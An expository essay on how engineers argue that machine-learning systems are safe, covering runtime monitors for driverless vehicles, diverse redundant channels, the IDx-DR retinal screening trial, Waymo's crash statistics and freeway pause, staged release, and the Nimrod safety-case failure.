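Suppose the driverless hospital shuttle travels at 20 km/h, its brakes take half a second to respond, and it then slows by 3 m/s every second. It needs about 8 m to stop. The recovery region is every situation in which the nearest obstacle ahead is more than 8 m away, and the backup applies the brakes at that distance whatever the network is doing.

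The scheme depends on knowing where the obstacle is. In ordinary Simplex designs both controllers receive the same interpretation of the sensor data, so if the camera network misses a person, the backup gets no information about that person either. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) examines four fatal crashes of cars under automated control and finds that each car had failed to detect, or had ignored, something in its path. The paper therefore gives the backup its own obstacle detector, a geometric algorithm that groups the readings of a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The algorithm only has to establish that something is there, not recognise it as a person.

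Its limits are simple enough to analyse. In a basic form, it detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar. With *a* at 5 mm per metre and *b* at zero (figures chosen for illustration), it detects a 10 cm obstacle from 20 m away. A car that brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second's delay can stop within 20 m from about 50 km/h, so that becomes the maximum safe speed. No comparable limit exists for a camera network. But the guarantee holds only under stated constraints, and it assumes that messages between the two layers never arrive late or get lost. Bansal and colleagues tested the complete design in simulation, with faults that they inserted deliberately.

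### Certified control

Jackson and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable, tolerant (it intervenes only when necessary) and sensitive (it prevents collisions in a wide range of conditions). They doubt that a monitor with its own perception can be all three. For example, a simple lidar monitor might brake if at least 10% of its readings are too close, but it would then stop for snowflakes and may still miss a motorcycle that blocks fewer than 10%. A monitor that can tell snowflakes from motorcycles needs software that is much harder to verify.

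Their solution, certified control, makes the main controller prove its case. To drive on, the controller has to submit a certificate, a selection of lidar readings that the sensor has signed so that nobody can forge them. The controller may leave out the readings it takes for snow, using any algorithm it likes, including a neural network. The monitor then checks three things:

- No reading is closer than the stopping distance.
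- The readings extend across the full width and height of the lane.
- The gaps between neighbouring readings stay below a set size.

If the controller wrongly leaves out a fallen branch, the certificate has a hole where the branch is, and the monitor rejects it. Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The monitor has 32 lines of code, while the controller has 2,162 including its libraries. The researchers proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used a solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 readings.

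Certified control avoids the specification problem for cameras rather than solving it. Nobody can define "is that a person?" in pixels, so it substitutes a question that engineers can define in metres, "is the lane clear for the next 8 m?" This helps where it is possible, but it loses information. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it may accept a certificate when a tall, very thin pole is in the lane. The certificate describes the lane at only one moment, so it does not account for a child on the pavement who is about to run into the lane. Jackson and colleagues also designed certificates for lane markings seen by a camera, but had not verified them.

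### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

An out-of-distribution detector needs no definition of a pedestrian because it only measures how unusual an input is. But a network can misjudge a familiar scene or handle an unusual one correctly. SMIRK's out-of-distribution filter, for example, rejected a construction worker whom the pedestrian detector had usually recognised.

Engineers can instead measure the conditions around the machine. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) does this for a self-parking car. It traces the hazard of hitting a pedestrian to measurable causes such as fog, rain, light and speed, and combines these with evidence about the model in a probabilistic network. During a drive, the network continually updates an estimate of how far to trust the obstacle detector.

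This is a sensible way to check whether the car is still in its operating domain, but someone has to set the domain's boundaries. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance refine theirs by learning rules from simulated drives. One rule puts the car outside its domain above about 44 km/h. Another, for the same light and fog, puts it inside above about 57 km/h unless the rain is very heavy. Together, these rules imply that speeding up can make the car safer, which is odd. Engineers need to review learned boundaries as much as learned detectors.

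A monitor's detection rate can also change when the network improves. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, trained a simulated robot to place objects on a tray while a fixed vision-language model monitored whether each attempt had succeeded. The robot's success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. In one common failure, the robot left the object hovering above the tray. The monitor wrongly accepted 31.1% of these failures at first and 50.0% by the end, because the remaining ones were harder to see. The whole system still improved, with accepted hovering failures falling from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. But a designer relying on the monitor's original detection rate would have predicted about 0.6%. A maker who retrains the network should therefore measure the monitor's detection rate again, even if the monitor has not changed.

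### Two networks that read runway signs

In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues (2023) protect one network with another. Their system reads airport signs through a camera so that an aircraft can warn the pilots, or brake, before it passes a holding position without permission. Aviation standards grade software by the severity of its failures, with level A the most critical. A single network had already met the requirements for level D, and the team aimed to reach level C.

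Different people built the two networks, using different designs and programming languages, and trained them on images from different flight simulators. A monitor compares the results and suppresses the output unless both networks report the same sign in roughly the same place. The area where their two boxes overlap must be at least 32% of the total area the boxes cover.

Much of the certification argument depends on the system's design. Of the 23 additional objectives for level C that Dmitriev and colleagues analysed, they met 14 directly and four by testing the network models instead of the final code. They had no direct evidence for the other five, which include tracing the network's design to its requirements and measuring test coverage, and justified them by pointing to the system's two networks and monitor.

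That justification depends on the claim that the networks rarely make the same mistake, but Dmitriev and colleagues give no figure for how often they do. They chose the 32% threshold to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, not to limit harm. Although the networks are built differently, the image requirements for both list the same three airports, the same kinds of weather and the same four times of day, none of them night. On a dark taxiway, both networks could miss the same sign, and the monitor would not detect the error because their outputs would agree.

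### How a shared cause undoes the multiplication

Suppose a driverless car is allowed to miss a person in at most one of every 10,000 emergencies. Its maker fits two detectors, either of which can trigger the brakes, and each misses one person in 1,000. If the misses were independent, both detectors would fail together in 0.001 × 0.001 of emergencies, or one in a million, which is a hundred times better than required.

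Now suppose that one emergency in 100 happens in fog, and that each detector misses one person in ten in fog and none otherwise. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, so testing them separately would show no difference. But both miss the person in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of emergencies, or one in 10,000.

| Relation between the detectors | Emergencies in which both fail, per million |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 |
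| Both fail only in fog, but independently of each other there | 100 |
| Both always miss the same people | 1,000 |

Fog alone uses up the whole safety margin, even though the detectors do not influence each other. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* that a failure of one channel is a sign that the situation is hard, so the other is more likely to fail too. Experiments with separately developed programs have confirmed that engineers cannot assume the programs fail independently. Diversity does help on average, and Airbus has used it in flight controls for decades without a known critical failure of the diverse parts. However, it is hard to determine how much diversity helps in a particular system.

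The maker can avoid the question by testing both detectors together, but that again takes 29,956 emergencies, this time with none missed by both. Multiplying the detectors' individual limits seems to give the same result from only the 299 emergencies needed to support a limit of one miss in 100 for each.

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplication is legitimate. It requires one channel so simple that it may have no design faults at all. They developed the idea from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler hard-wired system can each shut down the reactor. Let *p* be the probability that the complex channel fails on a demand, and *q* the probability that the simple channel contains any fault. If the simple channel is faultless, the pair never fails. If it has a fault, assume the worst, that it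 fails whenever the complex channel does. The failure probability of the pair is then at most

*p* × *q*.

With *p* at 0.001 and *q* at 0.01, the limit is one failure in 100,000 demands. The result holds even in difficult situations, because whether the simple channel has a fault does not depend on the situation. An assessor's doubts about *p* and *q* may still be linked, for instance if both depend on the same hazard analysis. Littlewood and Rushby give a separate method for that case. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a simple channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

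A second neural network cannot play this role, since nobody can plausibly claim that it has no faults. The 32-line lidar monitor is a better candidate, but its proof is not sufficient. A channel is "perfect" here only if it never fails dangerously, and code that matches its specification does not guarantee that. If the monitor correctly accepts a certificate and the car hits a thin pole, the monitor has still failed dangerously. Its maker would have to show that no such obstacle occurs in the operating domain, or count the possibility in *q*. The calculation should also include the sensor. Littlewood and Rushby cite a 2008 Airbus A330 accident in which a poor algorithm for cleaning up sensor data failed and had no diverse backup.

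### Needless stops and late ones

Extra protection can make needless interventions more common. If either of two channels can trigger the brakes, there are fewer misses but more false alarms. Requiring both to agree, as in the runway sign classifier, has the opposite effect. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore recommends measuring how much safety a monitor adds, how much hazard remains, and how much useful operation is lost. A monitor can reduce safety, as SMIRK's filter would if a missed pedestrian and a false detection did equal harm.

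A monitor that checks frequently needs a very low rate of false alarms per check. One that checks the road ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it raised one isolated false alarm per million checks, it would stop the car needlessly about every 28 hours. A limit of one needless stop in a million hours allows only one false alarm in 36 billion checks.

The harm a false alarm can do depends on the fallback. The hospital shuttle can usually stop safely, but a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight cannot stop. The ACAS Xu Safety Net avoids this problem because its fallback immediately provides the right advice. Handing control to a person is a weaker fallback, since people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop paying attention.

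The fallback also has to act early enough. The image requirements for the runway sign classifier cover signs between 10 and 16 m away. An aircraft taxiing at 15 knots travels almost 8 m in a second. If recognising the sign and applying the brakes takes one second, and the aircraft then slows by 2 m/s every second, it needs more than 22 m to stop. Even if both networks read the sign correctly at 16 m, the aircraft would roll past it.

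## Arguing from trials and operating records

A trial of the whole machine in real conditions can expose failures that engineers overlook when they check its parts, such as a warning that comes too late to stop the aircraft. A maker with good results from such a trial, or from years of service, has a simple argument: the system performed well enough in real use, or better than the people it replaces, so it will continue to do so. The argument has five premises:

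1. Future use resembles the use in the trial or the record.
2. The software is still the software that produced the results.
3. If the claim is a comparison, the comparison group is fair.
4. The maker counted every event that matters.
5. The record is long enough to cover the worst outcomes.

An argument from trials and operating records relies on outcomes such as injuries and missed diagnoses, so it doesn't require anyone to define a pedestrian in pixels. But these outcomes depend on the whole system, including its operators, so they are weak evidence about the neural network alone.

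### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. IDx-DR checks photographs of the retina for this damage and gives a result that no doctor has to review. In April 2018 it became the first autonomous AI diagnostic system authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The decision rested partly on a trial funded by the system's maker, IDx, and described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018).

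Between January and July 2017, ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease.

1. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye, and who had four hours of training, took two pictures of each eye. If IDx-DR rejected the pictures as too poor, they tried again, if necessary with drops to widen the pupils.
2. IDx-DR reported either that it had detected more than mild disease, the level at which guidelines recommend evaluation for treatment, or that it had not.
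3. Certified photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes. Three expert readers in Wisconsin, who did not know the system's results, graded these pictures by majority vote.

An outside company locked the software before the trial and kept IDx from accessing it or the results until the data were final, so IDx could not adjust the system to the patients it was failing on.

The trial measured sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the system clears. The designers set two figures for each measure in advance, with input from the FDA. The trial had to show statistically that performance was above the lower figure, and the designers hoped it would reach the higher one.

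| | To rule out | Hoped for | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

Abràmoff and colleagues conclude that IDx-DR exceeded its goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. The whole confidence interval for specificity lies above the goal, but the interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, even though the estimate is higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that IDx-DR finds more than 75% of cases, but not that it finds more than 85%.

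An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory collection of images, so an approver who relied on that figure would have expected 3 misses in 100 cases. In the clinics, the system missed 13 in 100. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons: beginners took the pictures, the experts judged from better pictures than the system received, and the trial took patients as they came.

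### The patients outside the 87%

The trial excluded people with blurred vision, persistent loss of vision or floaters, and anyone who had received laser treatment or injections in the eye. This is reasonable for a screening test, since such patients need a specialist anyway, but a clinic that screens them goes beyond the trial's evidence.

The calculation also left out some patients in the trial. Of the 892 who completed all procedures, 40 had no complete expert grade. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated the result assuming IDx-DR was wrong about all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, with a lower limit of 76.7%, so the system would still have passed. IDx-DR never accepted the pictures of another 33 patients, ten of whom had the disease. If a clinic sends such patients to a specialist, the system does them no harm. If the clinic treats a missing result as negative, the system in effect finds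 173 of 208 cases, or 83%.

Of the 73 patients Abràmoff and colleagues could not analyse, 47% were black, compared with 28% of those they could. They report no significant difference in race between the two groups, but chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand trials. The 73 include the people without an expert grade, so it is unclear how much of the gap IDx-DR caused. An approver should ask how much it caused, because a system can be equally accurate for everyone who gets a result and still give one group results less often.

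The trial also had too few cases at first, so the organisers began to recruit patients with poorly controlled blood sugar. They corrected the specificity for this change but not the sensitivity, which it may have raised because severe disease is easier to detect. The effect was probably small. IDx-DR found 37 of the 38 sight-threatening cases and 136 of the other 160, so its sensitivity would be about 85% even in a clinic with no severe cases.

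What a result means for a patient depends on how common the disease is. Among the 500 analysed patients recruited before or outside this special effort, 97 had it. In 1,000 similar patients, IDx-DR would refer 169 of the 194 who have the disease and miss 25. It would also refer about 75 people without the disease, nearly a third of all referrals. The argument covers only this disease. Six of 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma got a negative result, so a doctor who tells patients with a negative result that their eyes are healthy claims more than the trial supports.

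IDx-DR found 87% of cases, whereas ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly in earlier studies found 33%, 34% and 73% by the same standard. The comparison is loose because those studies involved different patients. But fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations, so the alternative to IDx-DR is often no examination at all, and IDx-DR is clearly an improvement on that.

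### Misses that leave no trace

A growing number of satisfied clinics adds little to a trial's evidence about the sensitivity of IDx-DR. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker had reported by 2026 that more than 1,000 clinics had the system. But a clinic does not send the patients it finds clear of disease to three expert readers. If the system misses a case, the clinic has no record of a failure, and the patient may not notice anything for years.

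The evidence from practice is clearer about access than about accuracy. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* mentions a randomised trial, ACCESS, in which an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. That is a benefit, but the completion rate would be the same if the system missed half the cases. The same survey describes a study that provides better data on accuracy. It tested a competing system, EyeArt, on 30,405 consecutive screenings in England's national programme. People already grade the images in that programme, so researchers could count the cases EyeArt missed. It found 95.7% of the cases that needed referral.

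After any change to the system, the old trial may no longer apply. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new preregistered study that the maker of IDx-DR ran in eight clinics in 2023, when it paired an improved version with a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture of each eye instead of two. Testing each version separately is the cleanest way to keep the software premise true. This works for a device that changes every few years, but it is less practical for Waymo's cars, which change much more often.

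### Waymo's safety case and its crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities and makes two separate arguments for their safety. Before it releases a new combination of software and hardware, it has to show an "absence of unreasonable risk" in a safety case. Waymo says on its safety data site that its engineers break down the possible hazards, set acceptance criteria, and check each candidate release against them. The checks cover the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the way the company operates it. The safety case also covers whether this process is adequate.

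Waymo uses the crash record afterwards to check its approval process. It reasons that if the releases it approved in this way have turned out to be safe, later ones probably will too, including in new cities. The record therefore supports software that has not yet carried a passenger only by supporting the method used to approve it. This inference is weaker than the one from the IDx-DR trial, which tested the same software that was authorised, but it is the only kind available to a maker who keeps improving the product.

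By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Their rate of crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off was also 82% lower, and their rate of injury crashes with pedestrians was 93% lower. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

### Making the comparison fair

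The crash rate per mile is harder to calculate for human drivers than for driverless cars. Companies must report even minor crashes of driverless cars to the federal government, while human drivers often don't report theirs at all. City streets are also more dangerous than freeways, and some districts are more dangerous than others. For its human benchmark, Waymo therefore uses police records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives most weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police.

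That last adjustment is the easiest to dispute, because it is a national estimate and local reporting may differ. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction about 74% instead of 82%. The airbag comparison also gives 82% without any such adjustment, so the conclusion hardly depends on it.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, solved the reporting problem by filtering the companies' crash reports. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

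| | Waymo's comparison | IIHS's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | about 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Treatment of unreported crashes | Raises the human count | Removes minor crashes from the driverless count |
| Reduction in all reportable crashes | not a headline figure | 68% |
| Reduction in injury crashes | 82% | 81% |

Two methods that correct the data in opposite directions give almost the same result for injuries. Together they are better evidence than either study alone, particularly since Waymo's own staff developed the figures for human drivers that Waymo uses.

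IIHS's results vary more between cities. Its reduction in all reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The Austin figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, according to Collision Repair Mag. A short record can just as easily make a company look safer than it is. Waymo's site shows a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars had driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so an average driver would have a 15% chance of having none.

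Some differences remain that nobody can yet correct for. Human mileage figures are annual averages, so Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day. This matters especially for fatal crashes. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues found in *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* that their rate is 6.2 times as high on weekend nights as on weekdays in daytime. If Waymo's taxis drive a larger share of their miles at night than human drivers do, the comparison is unfair to Waymo. None of the cities gets much snow, and analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars use only roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the record is evidence only about driving on mapped roads in places with little snow.

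Which human drivers to compare against is also debatable. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and people in old cars. A sober taxi driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Nobody publishes suitable mileage for sober drivers or taxi drivers, but insurers know the age of the cars they cover. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent cars with modern driver assistance, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

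The crash types give a further check on needless braking. Rear-end collisions account for 88 of Waymo's injury crashes, nearly half the total. Human drivers would have had 169, so the reduction is 48%, much smaller than the 96% at intersections. Some of the difference may come from Waymo's cars braking when following drivers don't expect it, but these figures already include any crashes caused by needless braking.

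The comparison is possible only because Waymo publishes its mileage. Companies must report crashes but not miles, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other operator. Remote staff also advise Waymo's cars in difficult situations, so the low crash rate reflects the performance of the cars and the staff together.

### About four deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that 271.3 million miles is a short distance. In 2023, 1.60 people died per 100 million miles on American roads other than freeways, according to Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), in *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*. At that rate, human drivers would have had

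271.3 × 1.60 / 100 ≈ 4.3 deaths

over the distance that Waymo's cars had driven. This is only a rough figure, because it uses a national average for a handful of cities, and it counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes. But it shows how little there is to compare.

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a meaningful comparison. Its figures for crashes with a serious injury or a death imply three such crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. At most three of the crashes it counted can therefore have been fatal. How much the record shows about deaths depends on how many were:

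- If none was fatal, the record shows with 95% confidence that the death rate is at least 31% below the human average.
- If all three were fatal, with one death in each, the record shows very little. An average human driver would have a 37% chance of causing three deaths or fewer over the same distance.

To show an 82% reduction in deaths, Waymo would need more than a billion miles without any.

The injury record can't fully stand in for the missing data on deaths. It would be surprising if cars with so few serious crashes killed people as often as human drivers do, but fatal crashes differ from ordinary ones in more than speed. On freeways, pedestrians are involved in 1% or less of the crashes that police record but in 9% to 21% of the fatal ones. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues warn against assuming that good results on mild crashes carry over, though they all work for Waymo and the warning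 runs against their employer's interest.

Simulating past crashes can provide some evidence of safety. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This supports the view that Waymo's cars avoid the mistakes that kill people, such as speeding, but it cannot reveal fatal mistakes that human drivers never make.

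### Into the construction zone

Waymo began taking passengers on California's freeways in November 2025. In May 2026, after incidents in construction zones, it paused freeway rides nationwide, made changes, and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On November 5, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. In San Francisco, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*.

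Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in the other states too. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The cars kept carrying passengers on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week.

Waymo says that the recent freeway incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they would not appear in its crash statistics even if the comparison had included freeways. But three cars entering a closed stretch of road where people may be working is a warning of future harm, and an approver who looked only at crashes would not have seen the danger until a crash happened.

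A system with a good average can also perform terribly in rare situations. On city streets, Waymo's cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. Suppose one mile in 10,000 is in a construction zone. The cars could then have an additional injury crash every 32 miles in those zones, and their overall rate would still be no worse than that of human drivers.

Such failures also tend to come in groups. Human drivers mostly make mistakes independently, but cars running the same software are likely to misread the same closure in the same way, which is probably why three cars entered the closure near Burlingame. A fleet can therefore go from a clean record to many incidents in a single day, without any change to its software, when road crews set out cones in an unfamiliar pattern.

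The events most weaken Waymo's argument from its release process. If that argument holds, the process should give similar results as the service expands. Freeways were an expansion, and the changes made after the incidents in May went through the process and did not solve the problem. The crash record on city streets is still as good as before, but it gives little reason to trust the cars on freeways, and California was right to treat the two kinds of road separately.

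### Old miles, new software

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It replies that researchers do the same for features such as automatic emergency braking, that smaller samples would have less statistical power, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown quickly.

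The last point is correct. Waymo (2026) put the total at more than 220 million miles at the end of March 2026, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the next three months, as many as in the whole period that IIHS studied. The results have also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, close to the 82% over 271.3 million. Waymo must have put out many releases in that time without making the average worse, which is the best evidence for its process.

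But pooling makes it easy to overlook a bad release. At the fleet's recent pace of about 17 million miles a month, Waymo should expect 11 injury crashes a month. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 23. That rate would still be 64% below the human one, and a single month would raise the overall average from 0.67 to only about 0.71 per million miles. Comparing the total with human drivers would not reveal the problem. To detect it, Waymo has to compare each release with the one before it, and by the end of that month the update would already have caused about 11 extra injury crashes.

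### Releasing in stages

Staged release limits this harm. The maker first tries a new version, or a new kind of road, with trained specialists at the wheel, then lets a few cars drive without them in a small area. If the number of bad events stays below a limit set in advance, the maker adds more cars or more territory. Otherwise it goes back a stage. Waymo has expanded in roughly this way. It opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023. It drove on freeways for years before taking passengers on them, and since the ban it has returned to testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

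The size of a stage determines what it can show. A maker can use the rule for failure-free tests to calculate how far its cars must drive without an event to show, with 95% confidence, that they do better than the average human driver on city streets.

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
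| Death | 0.016 | 187 million |

A stage of a million miles is therefore enough to catch a release that injures people as often as human drivers do, though about four injury crashes would happen during it. No practical stage is long enough to reveal a change in the death rate, so for deaths the maker has to rely on other evidence, such as simulated crashes and close calls.

Staged release also needs someone to count the events. David Harkey, president of IIHS, said the current federal system is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large expansion. Without published mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether an operator stayed within its limits.

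Critics may ask why the public should take part in these stages instead of waiting until the cars are much better. Waymo points to a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This reasoning is sound if the cars are safer from the start. Waymo has shown that they are for injuries on city streets, but not for deaths or for freeways, so relying on the model there means assuming what the stages are meant to test.

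The freeway events also show that the value of a stage depends on how well it covers difficult situations. A million ordinary miles may include few closures, so the maker should set a target for encounters as well as for miles. California will keep its restriction until Waymo can show that its cars detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles safely. If specialists took the cars past 299 closures and the software tried to enter none, that would support a limit of one entry per 100 closures. A fleet that met 1,000 closures a week could drive into ten of them each week without exceeding that limit.

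## How much confidence an argument deserves

Any of the arguments described so far can contain errors that its authors and reviewers miss. SMIRK's developers, for example, concluded that it met its requirements even though its filter often rejected a construction worker. An approver therefore has to judge how far to trust an argument, as well as what it concludes. In one well-documented failure, an aircraft with no machine learning on board exploded 18 months after engineers and officials finished its safety case.

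### The hazard that already had a number

On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had escaped into a bay in the lower fuselage and touched a very hot air duct. The crew could not reach the bay, and it had no fire suppression system.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to three design changes. Engineers fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the system in about 1979 and added permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger and prevented the loss.

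The work on the safety case took almost four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the *London Review of Books* article *Normalisation of deviance*. It failed in four steps:

1. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, listed the hazards but left 40% of them "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both.
2. At meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that the work was complete, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained open.
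3. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.
4. The Ministry of Defence's project team, which had not read the reports carefully either, then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

The engineers had identified the fatal hazard, but nobody dealt with it. Haddon-Cave blames a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. This is an argument from an operating record, and nobody checked its premises. The aircraft were ageing, the air force was flying them harder than before, and a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

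### What critics say, and how defenders reply

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT and the best-known critic of safety cases, warns in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone writing a safety case starts with the conclusion that the system is safe and then collects support for it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that Leveson's criticisms echo the main problems in the Nimrod case. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce.

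Another criticism is that safety cases reward paperwork. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* describes a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. In a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave described how consultants who may never have seen the aircraft write long documents, partly to justify their invoices, and how auditors check that the process was followed instead of asking whether the argument is any good. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in its safety case, and very few knew it existed.

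Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the armed forces write them with help from crews and maintenance staff. Haddon-Cave said that December that the ministry had accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. A new name probably changes little by itself. Involving maintenance staff is a better idea, because they know how an old aircraft differs from its drawings and have friends who fly in it.

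Defenders of safety cases question whether other methods are any less prone to confirmation bias. Peter Ladkin (2014), of the University of Bielefeld, asked on a mailing list for safety engineers why the people who check civil aircraft designs for the American regulator do not suffer badly from the same bias. A message in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reports that some companies present the same case for the same equipment under both systems, and that assessors work the same way in each. These are one expert community's impressions, not measurements. If they are right, the bias is not peculiar to safety cases, but an approver still has to deal with it.

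The hardest criticism to answer is that nobody has shown that safety cases make systems safer. In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, agree that the evidence is poor. They reject some other criticisms, such as the claim that engineers always write the safety case after finishing the design, but they consider confirmation bias a credible risk. The main investigation of whether the method works relied on published literature and interviews. A controlled trial would mean developing the same system twice, once with a safety case and once without, and few companies would pay for that. Most other safety methods lack this evidence too, so its absence is no reason to prefer one of them. But it means an approver cannot trust an argument just because it follows the recommended method.

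Researchers also know little about how reliably reviewers find mistakes. In one exercise, two reviewers searched the same argument for fallacies. One found 15 and the other 18, but they had only four in common. Much of the difference arose because one of them stopped flagging a faulty inference that kept recurring, and the exercise was not designed to test whether reviewers agree. Even so, one reviewer's approval seems to be weak evidence that no mistakes remain.

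### Looking for reasons to be wrong

The main remedy for confirmation bias is to assign people to find defeaters. A defeater can be a reason to doubt a claim, the inference that supports it, or the evidence behind the inference. The argument based on the hospital shuttle's 3,000 test crossings for its pedestrian detector could have defeaters of all three kinds.

| Target of the doubt | Defeater | What could settle it |
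|---|---|---|
| The claim that the detector rarely misses people | It does not recognise people in wheelchairs | Trials with wheelchairs |
| The inference from test crossings to future ones | All the crossings took place in summer, and low winter sun may dazzle the camera | Winter trials, or a rule against driving in low sun |
| The evidence that there were no misses | The log lists only people whom the detector reported, so a miss leaves no entry | A separate count from video |

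If the doubt about wheelchairs is correct, the designers have to improve the detector or restrict its use. If the doubt about the log is correct, the detector may still be good, but the designers have no evidence that it is.

The Software Engineering Institute (2012), at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on philosophy and law to develop eliminative argumentation, a way of reasoning about confidence in safety arguments. In this approach, confidence grows as designers eliminate reasons for doubt, called defeaters. If they run the wheelchair trials and count people on the video, and both doubts prove unfounded, they have eliminated two of the three defeaters, but this fraction is not the probability that the detector is safe.

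The fraction has serious weaknesses as a score. It gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, and it falls whenever someone finds a new defeater, so a team can get a higher score by ending the search early. Counting closed hazards would have given the Nimrod a score of 60%, and the fire risk was among the other 40%. The list of remaining doubts is more useful to an approver than the score.

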